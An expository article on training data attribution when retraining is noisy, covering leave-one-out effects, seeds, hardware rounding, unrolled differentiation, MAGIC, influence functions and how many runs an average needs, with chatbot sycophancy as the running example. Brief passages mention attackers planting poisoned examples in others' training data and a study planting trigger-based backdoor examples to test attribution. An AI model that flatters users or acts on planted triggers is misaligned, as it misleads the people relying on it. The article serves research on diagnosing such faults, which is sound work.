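# What it means for a training example to cause a model's behavior when retraining is noisy

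## Training data, retraining and chance

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on particular examples in its training data. Researchers ask the counterfactual question of how the model would behave if its developers had left a given example out. The idea comes from statistics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a way to judge how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Researchers now apply it to language models, often to trace a fault such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A developer with a sycophantic chatbot would like to identify which data produced the sycophancy and then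 remove that data.

Training involves chance, so training a model twice on the same data usually produces two different models. If a developer removes an example, retrains, and gets a less sycophantic model, the removal may be responsible, or the second run may have differed by chance. More runs reduce that doubt, but they do not settle what it means to say that the example caused the behavior. Because one dataset can yield many models, "the effect of this example" can refer to several quantities, which can lead to different conclusions.

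### Runs, seeds and measurements

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from some setting of the weights and goes through the data in small batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the model's error, or loss, on that batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure and produces one model. Developers usually train language models in stages, first on a large body of text and then on smaller sets of conversations or of preferred and rejected answers. In an attribution study, the run may be any one of these stages.

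A measurement is a number, taken from the trained model, that someone wants to explain. Attribution research mostly uses the loss on a single question. Sycophancy takes more work to measure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with eleven prompts of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Their measurement is the percentage of right answers that the model abandons, averaged over the eleven prompts.

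How much a training example matters depends on which effect is measured, even when chance plays no part. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the exact effects of training examples on a simple image classifier. They ranked the examples by their effect on the loss for a test image, then by their effect on the raw score behind the same prediction, and the two rankings differed significantly. Similarly, an example that strongly affects how often a chatbot backs down when challenged may have little effect on how often it praises a bad essay.

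Here D is the dataset, s is the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and f(D, s) is the measurement on the model trained on D with seed s. This notation covers three steps that Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) list separately in *MAGIC*: choosing the data, applying the learning algorithm and evaluating the result. Everything else about the procedure, such as the network's design, the size of each weight adjustment and the number of epochs, stays constant and doesn't appear in the notation. These settings make up the training recipe, and a different recipe means a different f. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, include the settings in their notation, separately from the random choices.

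### Where the chance comes from

Most networks start from random weights. The training program then shuffles the data, and the order of the examples affects the outcome because each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. Many training recipes also add randomness on purpose. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one part, and augmentation randomly alters the examples, such as by flipping images left to right. Summers and Dinneen (2021) list all of these sources of variation in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, along with low-level hardware arithmetic.

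The sources of randomness vary with the type of training. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so in the speech-recognition experiments of *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) the seed could affect results only through data order and dropout. Starting weights also vary when developers use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a few small added matrices, because some of those matrices start out random. Reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model samples its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. The seeds in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) controlled this sampling, the shuffling of the data and the starting values of the LoRA matrices.

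When a model trains on answers it samples, D and s are not fully separate, because the seed affects what the model learns from. Removing an example is also more complicated, because it may change the answers the model later generates and trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts this change as part of the example's effect.

Hardware is the least obvious source of randomness. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the partial results may be combined in a different order each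 time.

Setting a seed does not prevent this. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, results may differ between processor types even with identical seeds. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics chip and an Apple one.

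Training amplifies small rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with the same random choices, but in one run they changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the machine could represent. After three epochs, the two models' accuracy differed by ten percentage points. Most of that gap closed by the end of training, but the final models still differed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) find in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances reliably drive runs apart at the start of training and that this sensitivity fades quickly. However, when Summers and Dinneen introduced ongoing randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs, the final models varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start.

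Engineers can remove the randomness that comes from hardware. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once the researchers had eliminated the other randomness, while on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps. Graphics processors have deterministic settings, but these usually make computation slower. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek wrote its own deterministic routines for training a large language model, partly to make faults easier to trace, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Unless the arithmetic is repeatable, f(D, s) is a single number only if s stands for run-to-run differences in rounding as well as the chosen seed.

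### The leave-one-out effect

Suppose for a moment that training involves no chance at all, so that the measurement depends only on the data and we can write it f(D). The leave-one-out effect of an example z is then

f(D) − f(D∖z),

where D∖z is the dataset without z. A positive value means that the example raises the measurement. (Some works subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.) Finding the effect of every example in a dataset of n takes n + 1 training runs: one on the full data and one for each omission.

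For some learners, retraining on the same data gives the same model. In linear regression with enough data, one setting of the weights fits best, and a sound procedure finds it every time. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes a similar case, in which the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). They computed how that point shifts as an example's weight in the loss changes. The resulting influence function uses derivatives instead of retraining to estimate the effect of removing an example. *Under the Influence* (2026) still states this leave-one-out effect as the target of influence functions, but warns that it is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

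The loss of a neural network has many low regions, and the seed helps to decide where a run ends up. With the seed back in place, the formula becomes

f(D, s) − f(D∖z, s′),

and nothing in the original definition fixes s or s′. One could hold them equal, draw them separately, or average over many values of both. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the deterministic formula for simplicity and adds that, for most modern models, it should be an average over starting weights and batch orders. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, want more than an average. They treat each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, and ask how the whole distribution shifts when an example goes. These are different quantities, and calling all of them "influence" hides the choice.

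Holding s and s′ equal takes care, because a shuffling routine given the same seed will generally produce unrelated orders for 1,000 examples and for 999. A comparison meant to isolate one example would then also reshuffle all the others. *LoRIF* (2026) checked an attribution method against real retraining using paired seeds, meaning that the runs with and without an example shared their starting weights, the order of the data in each epoch and the division into batches.

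### Ten runs and three examples

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot ten times on the same data, using a different seed each time, and measures its sycophancy rate in percent. The developer then repeats all ten runs without example A, again without example B, and again without example C. The seeds are paired, so every random choice is the same across each row of the table. The effects are far larger than a single example would normally have, to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A, B and C can also be read as small batches of data.

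| Run | Full data | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| 8 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| 9 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

Removing A lowers every run by one point. Removing B lowers the tenth run by ten points and changes nothing else. Removing C leaves every run at 20, so four runs become less sycophantic, four become more so, and two do not change.

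In practice, investigators never see the whole table. Suppose one of them can do only two runs, one with A and one without, and doesn't pair the seeds. The table allows 100 such pairs. In 44 of them, the model trained without A is more sycophantic than the one trained with it, which would suggest that A reduces sycophancy. Only 12 pairs give the true difference of one point. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the habit behind this mistake. Its researchers had been comparing training recipes by single scores, tacitly assuming that a second run of the same recipe would give the same score.

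But suppose the investigator does have the whole table, with no uncertainty left about any entry. Which example caused the sycophancy?

### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says "this data produced sycophancy" may be stating a fact about one particular model. A company investigating a chatbot it has already released wants to know how the model its users talked to would have turned out with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom separate this question from how a newly trained model would behave. If the released chatbot came from the tenth run, B added ten points to its sycophancy rate, C added eight and A added one. If it came from the first run, B made no difference, A added one point, and C lowered the rate by eight points.

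The same words may instead describe the training recipe, meaning what training on this data tends to produce, whatever the seed. Most scientific claims are of this kind. When Blank and colleagues trace sycophancy to the way developers generate preference data, they intend the conclusion to apply beyond the models they trained. The survey of influence analysis describes an attacker who plants harmful examples in someone else's training data. The attacker cannot know the victim's starting weights or batch order, and so needs examples that work across most of them. Even for a claim about the recipe, "tends to" leaves open which kind of effect is meant. Example A shifts every outcome a little, example B shifts one outcome in ten by a lot, and example C changes how widely the outcomes spread.

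Or the speaker may be giving advice about what to remove next time. A developer about to train again does not know how the next run will go, and will probably also change the rest of the dataset by dropping many examples and adding new ones. The advice also depends on the developer's goal. A developer who trains a single model and must keep its sycophancy rate at or below 25 percent should remove C, because two in ten runs on the full data exceed that limit and none do without C. One who can do all ten runs and will release the best model should keep C, because without it no run gets below 20 percent.

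People easily confuse one reading with another. Suppose an investigator studies the tenth model, correctly finds that B added ten points to its rate, and then deletes B before the next run. If the ten runs are typical, there is a nine in ten chance that the deletion will change nothing.

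## The effect on one particular trained model

The narrowest reading of "this data produced sycophancy" concerns one released model. It keeps every random choice of that model's run as it was and removes only the example. The single-run effect of an example z is

f(D, s) − f(D∖z, s),

with the same s in both terms. In the ten-run table, this is a subtraction within one row, and it gave 1 for A, 0 for B and −8 for C in run 1, against 1, 10 and 8 in run 10.

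The case for this definition is that many questions about training data concern a particular model that already exists, and an average over retrained models doesn't answer them. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that earlier attribution methods could estimate only the average effect of training examples across training runs.

### The part of the error that comes from the seed

Suppose a method predicts the measurement for an altered dataset D′, and call the prediction p. Its squared error, averaged over seeds, splits into two parts:

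E[(p − f(D′, s))²] = (p − E[f(D′, s)])² + Var[f(D′, s)].

E is the average over seeds, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from that average. Ilyas and Engstrom call the first part reducible, because a better method can shrink it, and the second irreducible, because it is the same for every method. Without example A, the ten runs average 19 and have a variance of 24. A method that predicts 19 has no reducible error, but its prediction for a single run is typically off by about five points, which is five times the effect of A.

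Once the seed is fixed, f(D′, s) is a single number for each dataset, so its variance is zero. For run 10 without A, that number is 27, and a good enough method could predict it exactly. The prediction can still be difficult, but any error comes from the method.

Ilyas and Engstrom describe the seed's part of the error as "fundamentally unattributable to data". That is right for any one dataset, but the size of this part can depend on the data. For example, removing C reduces the variance from 24 to zero.

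### Carrying a derivative through training

Repeating the run once for every example usually takes too much compute. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara instead estimated the effects from the original run in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). They used unrolled differentiation, which calculates how a slight change to one example would propagate through every later step of training.

Give each example i an importance wᵢ, which multiplies its loss. An importance of 1 is normal and 0 means the example is absent. The plan is to find how the measurement responds when z's importance moves slightly away from 1, and then to extend that response in a straight line down to 0. In plain batch-by-batch training, one step changes the network's weights θ as follows:

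θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/b) Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ).

The sum runs over the b examples in the batch. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ℓᵢ points in the direction in which example i's loss rises fastest.

Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to z's importance. It starts at zero, because the starting weights do not depend on z. Differentiating the update gives the rule that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, apart from a sign:

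rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ − (η/b) ∇ℓ_z(θₜ).

Hₜ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the batch's loss curves, and I is the identity matrix. The last term applies only at steps whose batch contains z, so r doesn't change until z first appears. Then z's gradient shifts the weights, and at every later step the factor (I − ηHₜ) shrinks or enlarges that shift, because the changed weights alter the other examples' gradients. Multiplying the final r by the gradient of the measurement gives the estimated effect of z.

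For example, in a network with a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the push by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so about 11 percent of it remains after ten steps. If the curvature is −2, the factor is 1.2 and the push grows about sixfold over the same ten steps.

Therefore, an example's effect depends on when it appears in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two identical examples can have different effects if one comes early and the other late, and that an early example has less effect when similar ones follow it. In a language model with 410 million weights, they estimated that influence was high very briefly at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

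The rule above follows one example forward through training. Finding every example's effect on one measurement takes less computation if we start from the final measurement and work backward, but that requires the network's state at every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest network anyone had exactly unrolled by 2024 had about 300,000 weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids storing every state by saving a few and recreating the others by rerunning short stretches of training. The reruns must reproduce the original training exactly, so the method needs fixed random choices for a practical reason as well as a conceptual one. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, applies this procedure to the importance of each training example.

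The measurement must also have a usable derivative. A sycophancy rate is a count of abandoned answers, and a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change the count. An investigator would have to substitute something continuous, such as the probability that the model abandons its answer, and the choice of substitute matters. Li and colleagues planted examples that taught a language model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. One attribution method, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying the planted examples when it used the model's score for the target answer, but 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response.

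### The inverse-Hessian formula

The classical influence function skips the history of the run and uses only the trained weights:

f(D) − f(D∖z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ).

Here m is the measurement as a function of the network's weights, n is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian of the average loss over the whole dataset. Reading from the right, z's gradient gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. H⁻¹ converts that push into a movement of the loss's lowest point. The movement is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of m then converts the movement into a change in the measurement.

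Bae and colleagues derive nearly the same formula from unrolled differentiation. In the one-weight network, suppose that z gives the same push at every step and that the curvature stays at 2. Each later step multiplies the effect of a push by 0.8, so the total effect is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5 times z's gradient, and 0.5 is one divided by the curvature. With many weights, the same sum gives H⁻¹, and the factor 1/n appears because z is in only some of the batches.

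The derivation averages over the random choice of batches, and it assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant and that training lasts long enough for old pushes to fade. Bae and colleagues relax this by dividing training into segments and making the assumption only within each one. The influence function is then roughly the one-segment case. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general link, for the whole distribution of trained models.)

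This matters for anyone investigating a released model. The formula uses gradients at that model's weights but does not include when z appeared in training, so two copies of an example always get the same score. The score is closer to an average over batch orders than to the effect in this particular run. The difference can be large even without approximation. On a simple image classifier, Li and colleagues ranked examples by their exact effect through one further training step and by the inverse-Hessian response, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

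### How well MAGIC predicts deletions

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a small image classifier on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. They removed a random 1 percent of the pictures, retrained with every random choice fixed, and recorded the loss on a test picture. They repeated this for many random removals and compared the ranking of the actual losses with MAGIC's predicted ranking. The rank correlation, averaged over 50 test pictures, was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on some 270,000 instruction examples. MAGIC's correlation there was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, whereas the earlier methods' predictions had to be rescaled before they could be plotted on the same graph as the true values.

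Part of the gap exists because the earlier methods try to predict the average over seeds, while this test scores them on the outcomes of one seed. Even a perfect prediction of the averages would fall short of a full score, though probably not by enough to explain a score of 0.25.

Both experiments also removed random groups of hundreds or thousands of examples rather than one suspicious example, and measured the loss on a single test item rather than a behavior such as sycophancy. MAGIC became less accurate as the removals grew toward 20 percent of the data, as one would expect of a straight-line extrapolation. Removing a single example is a much smaller change, so the extrapolation should hold at least as well, but the effect is also much smaller and therefore harder to detect.

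Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That may be acceptable for one overall sycophancy score, but hardly for explaining each of a thousand answers separately.

### Smoothness

The straight line is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' importance produce only small changes in the derivative. Suppose that lowering an example's importance from 1 to 0.99 cuts the sycophancy rate by 0.01 points. If training is smooth, lowering it to 0.98 should cut the rate by about 0.02 points. If training is not smooth, lowering it to 0.98 might instead raise the rate by three points, and the derivative at 1 would not help predict what happens at 0.

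Ordinary training often fails this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of standard training recipes were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They devised a test that uses three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small change to the data and one with twice that change. It checks whether each of the network's weights moves in the same direction over both halves of the change. For an image classifier, wider layers, a smaller final output and earlier normalization layers all improved the result but slightly reduced accuracy. For the Gemma experiment, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to the update rule to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large.

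Without smoothness, the single-run effect still exists, and anyone who can repeat the run can find it, but adding up a score for each example fails to predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom state that no method that adds up scores this way can work well on a recipe that isn't smooth, and nearly all attribution methods do so.

This weakens the case for the definition in the situation that motivates it. A company cannot smooth the training recipe of a chatbot it has already released, and if it retrains with a smoother recipe, it gets precise answers about a different model. Ilyas and Engstrom's workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The method then does not measure the influence of the data used in those first steps, which Wang and colleagues found to be high.

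### What "the same run without this example" means

The phrase "everything else fixed" is ambiguous, because removing an example leaves an empty place in its batch, and we have to specify what happens to it.

Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0. Each training example is a number, and each step moves the weight halfway toward the average of the batch. The batches are (2, 6), (10, 6) and (8, 0), so the weight goes from 0 to 2, then to 5, and ends at 4.5. The measurement is the final weight, and z is the 10 in the second batch.

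| What replaces z | Batches | Final weight | Effect of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap, dividing by the old batch size | (2, 6), (gap, 6), (8, 0) | 3.5 | 1 |
| A gap, dividing by the new batch size | (2, 6), (6), (8, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
| A spare example, 12 | (2, 6), (12, 6), (8, 0) | 4.75 | −0.25 |
| The next example, with all later ones moved up | (2, 6), (6, 8), (0) | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The effect of z ranges from −0.25 to 2.25, even though the seed, the starting weight and the remaining examples are the same throughout. A three-step run exaggerates the differences, but they don't disappear in longer runs.

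Hara and colleagues remove the example z from its batch without replacing it, and still divide by the old batch size. MAGIC likewise sets z's weight to zero and leaves the batches unchanged. This disturbs the run least and is mathematically convenient, but no developer would train this way, with one batch producing a slightly smaller update than the rest. Replacing z with another example measures z's effect relative to that replacement. This is the right comparison for asking what would have happened if an annotator had written a blunt answer instead of a flattering one.

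Moving the later examples up is closest to what would have happened if nobody had collected z, but it changes the contents of almost every later batch. Order matters a good deal in training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five small language models that differed only in data order had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0072, compared with 0.0082 when the starting weights varied too. Moving every example up one place is a much smaller change than a reshuffle, but it can reintroduce some of the variation that the fixed seed was meant to prevent.

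Some experiments in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) use another convention, in which the counterfactual run skips whole updates that contained mislabeled data. The learning-rate schedule advances as if those updates had happened, but the momentum, a running average of past updates, does not. When a model learns from its own answers, the definition in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* rules out reusing the answers from the original run. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends that researchers report how they ordered the data and how they handled stored quantities such as momentum. A single-run effect is hard to interpret without those details.

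### How far a small change travels

Training can amplify even a rounding error, so the choice of convention can matter. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷ early in training led to a substantially different network. Kwok and colleagues also found early sensitivity, but it had dropped sharply by 0.5 percent of the way through training. The gap they measured between disturbed and undisturbed runs widened, but not exponentially. That is better than the worst case Hara and colleagues derived, in which the error of the unrolled estimate can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

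Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, which may help explain MAGIC's success in fine-tuning. However, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) identifies the drift between the original and retrained networks as the main reason influence functions perform worse than expected in deep learning.

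Most of this work measures losses or distances between networks. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured a behavior much closer to sycophancy. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions, and recorded how often it admitted failure when it got a puzzle wrong. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch into smaller pieces before summing the results, which affects only the rounding. Across six such settings, the model admitted between 19 and 85 percent of its failures, while the share of puzzles it solved ranged only from 33 to 46 percent. When they repeated a run with the same setting, all five repeats matched to the last bit.

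Some of these differences begin partway through training. Feng and colleagues also saved the complete state of a run halfway through and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final admission rate ranged from 11 to 88 percent.

Deleting an example is a larger disturbance than regrouping a sum. In a setting like this one, deleting almost any example might move the admission rate by tens of points, regardless of its content. The effect on that single run would be real, but an investigator would learn almost nothing about the example from it. An investigator can check for this by repeating the same run with a different unrelated example deleted each time. If those deletions move the admission rate as much as deleting the suspected example does, that example's content probably isn't the explanation.

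### From one run to many

Bae and colleagues give the related reason for preferring averages that the effect of a deletion on any single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". This is a weak objection when the question is about a released model, since the idiosyncrasies are part of what the company wants explained, but it is a strong objection to using the result for anything else. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data that seems unimportant in one run may matter in the next, so deleting it may unexpectedly reduce performance.

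Ilyas and Engstrom reply that nothing is lost by starting from single runs, because anyone who knows the single-run effects can average them. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

E[f(D, s) − f(D∖z, s)] = E[f(D, s)] − E[f(D∖z, s)].

B has an effect of 0 in nine runs and 10 points in run 10, which averages to 1 point. The average alone doesn't show that B added ten points in run 10, so the single-run effects contain more information. They also take more computing power to obtain. With MAGIC, ten seeds would take the computing power of 30 to 50 training runs for each measurement.

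Averaging over many seeds also removes some of the problems with choosing how to fill a removed example's place. If moving later examples up changes a run unpredictably, this raises the measurement in some runs and lowers it in others, so the changes cancel in the average. If one particular example fills the place instead, its effect does not cancel, because the same substitute goes into every run.

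## The average effect over many retrainings

A developer who is about to retrain can't choose the luck of the next run, so the useful comparison is between what training tends to produce with an example and what it tends to produce without it. The average effect of an example z is the difference between the two:

E[f(D, s)] − E[f(D∖z, s)],

where E again averages over seeds. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the expected leave-one-out score and subtract the other way round, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it mean influence. In the ten-run table, the sycophancy rate averages 20 percent on the full data, 19 without A, 19 without B and 20 without C. The average effects are therefore 1, 1 and 0.

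Each half of the formula can be estimated from its own set of runs, but the researcher has to choose which seeds to average over. Someone fine-tuning an existing model will start from the same weights next time, so they should average only over what will vary, such as the order of the data. Someone training from scratch should also vary the starting weights. These two choices can give different averages, and one may take many more runs to estimate than the other.

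### Rankings that change with the seed

The proposal to average came from evidence that influence scores are unstable. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s (1,000 training images) and the letter A from B (about 800). They removed one training image at a time, retrained, and recorded how the loss changed on each of 200 test images. The runs with and without an image started from the same weights, so these were single-run effects.

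They then repeated the experiment with different starting weights, using four seeds in all. If an image's effect depended mainly on the image, the rankings from two seeds would agree. The rank correlation between seeds was 0.04 for the digits and below 0.01 for the letters. Of the tenth of images that mattered most under one seed, about 19 percent (digits) and 12 percent (letters) were also in the top tenth under another, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Changing only the order of the data, or only the batch size, gave similarly poor agreement.

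Karthikeyan and Søgaard argued that influence scores should be averaged over many trained models. To check whether averages are more stable, they computed them twice, from two separate sets of 20 models. For a method that sums gradient similarities over the course of training, averaging raised the rank correlation between two sets of scores from 0.75 to 0.94 on the digits and from 0.93 to 0.99 on the letters. For actual leave-one-out retraining, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13 on the digits and stayed at about zero on the letters.

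They took the instability as a reason to stop using leave-one-out retraining as the standard for judging other methods. But the letters may have had stable average effects that 20 models were too few to reveal. When scores from single seeds correlate at 0.01, a standard formula for the reliability of averages predicts that averages over 20 seeds will correlate at only about 0.17, and that a correlation of 0.9 would take about 900 seeds. For the digits, the same formula predicts a rise to about 0.5, so more runs may help less than the formula suggests. The stability of the gradient method's scores is not evidence that they are right, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

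### Testing whether an effect differs from zero

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) kept leave-one-out retraining as the standard but treated each score as a random variable, with a spread as well as an average. Their training sets, 150 handwritten digits and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, were small enough for them to retrain the model without each image in turn. They trained ten times on each version of the data and saved the model after each of the last five epochs, which gave 50 models with a given image and 50 without it.

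For each pair of a training image and a test image, they tested the hypothesis that the true effect is zero. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there is no effect. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to accept that an effect is real.

| Training data | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | Starting weights | 0.33 |
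| 150 digits | Composition of the batches | 0.03 |
| 500 photographs | Starting weights | 0.69 |
| 500 photographs | Composition of the batches | 0.49 |

Starting weights contributed more noise than the batches did. Fine-tuning can still be noisy, even though its starting weights usually stay the same. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained network on the same 150 digits, varying only the batches, the average p-value was 0.79. The average was 0.76 for the small network when they trained it on the full set of 60,000 digits with varying starting weights. Combinations with a clear effect appeared in every experiment they charted with the small networks, but hardly ever with the large one.

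The exact p-values are somewhat unreliable. To estimate the noise, the test compares every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, and counts the 2,500 differences as separate observations. They come from only ten runs on each side, so this makes effects look more certain than they are. The test also overstates the noise in another way, because the researchers trained from each set of starting weights both with and without the image, but the test doesn't account for which models belong together. The average p-value of 0.69 also suggests a problem, since a sound test averages 0.5 when no image has any effect and less when some do. The study gives good reason to think that noise is often much larger than the effect of a single image, in line with the 2021 results, but it doesn't reliably show how many images have a real effect.

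Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only where the effect is large compared with its variation. They also warn against estimates that vary much less than the effect they estimate. On the digits with varying starting weights, scores based on the angle between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.33 for actual retraining.

### Evidence from larger numbers of seeds

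Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond to the earlier studies that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the results of retraining with predictions from unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 as they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They drew the seeds for runs with and without an example independently, so the result did not depend on pairing runs by seed. The average effects were tiny compared with the spread between runs, but the method could predict them.

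*LoRIF* reports a similar test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. The researchers trained the model on 1,024 passages of text, then retrained it with one passage left out, for each of 50 passages they had chosen at random before computing any scores. They did this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. The rank correlation between the measured average effects and the method's scores, averaged over 487 test passages, was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for an older method. Errors in the method and noise left in the averages must both keep the correlation below 1, but a correlation of 0.4 would be very unlikely if the averages were only noise.

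The average has since become a common target for attribution methods. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends averaging leave-one-out scores over the randomness of training. The linear datamodeling score, a standard benchmark, also uses average results, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) explain in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Unlike leave-one-out scores, it removes many examples at once. *f-INE* instead continues the hypothesis-testing approach. Its scores varied 64 percent less across three seeds than those of LESS, an earlier gradient-based method, but this does not show that they are more accurate.

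### How many runs an average takes

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an example raises the sycophancy rate by one point, and that the rate has a standard deviation of five points between runs, roughly as in the ten-run table. The investigator does n runs with the example and n without, all with independent seeds. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error (its typical distance from the true effect) of

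5 × √(2/n).

With ten runs on each side, this is 2.2 points, more than twice the effect.

The usual standard is a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect when it is there. To meet it, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 1 = 2.8 × 5 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 5² × 2.8² ≈ 390.

The investigator needs about 390 runs with the example and another 390 without it.

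Testing each model on more questions does not reduce the number of runs needed, because the five-point spread reflects real differences between models, not measurement error. Smaller effects require many more runs, since n grows with the square of the ratio of the spread to the effect. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point, which is still large for one example among many thousands, takes about 39,000 runs on each side.

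The same runs on the full data can serve as the baseline for every example, so checking 50 examples takes 51 sets of runs rather than 100. But checking more examples produces more false alarms. At the 5 percent significance level, about 50 of every 1,000 examples with no effect will appear to have one.

### Paired seeds

Paired seeds can make the same comparison much cheaper. An unusually sycophantic seed may raise both rates in a pair, and the subtraction cancels what they have in common. When both sides have the same standard deviation σ, the difference within a pair has a variance of

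2σ²(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between paired results across seeds. The number of pairs needed falls from about 390 to 390 × (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 halves it, and a correlation of 0.9 brings it down to 39. At very high correlations the formula suggests only a handful of pairs, which is too optimistic, because the investigator must also estimate the spread from those few pairs.

For A the correlation is 1. Every pair differs by exactly one point, so the investigator would see the pattern after a few pairs. B's effect is ten points in one run out of ten and nothing in the others, so the differences have a variance of 9, and the same calculation gives about 70 pairs. That is far fewer than the several hundred runs needed on each side without pairing, but an investigator who stops after ten pairs has a 35 percent chance of seeing no difference. Pairing doesn't help with C, because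 every run without C gives 20 and there is no shared variation to cancel.

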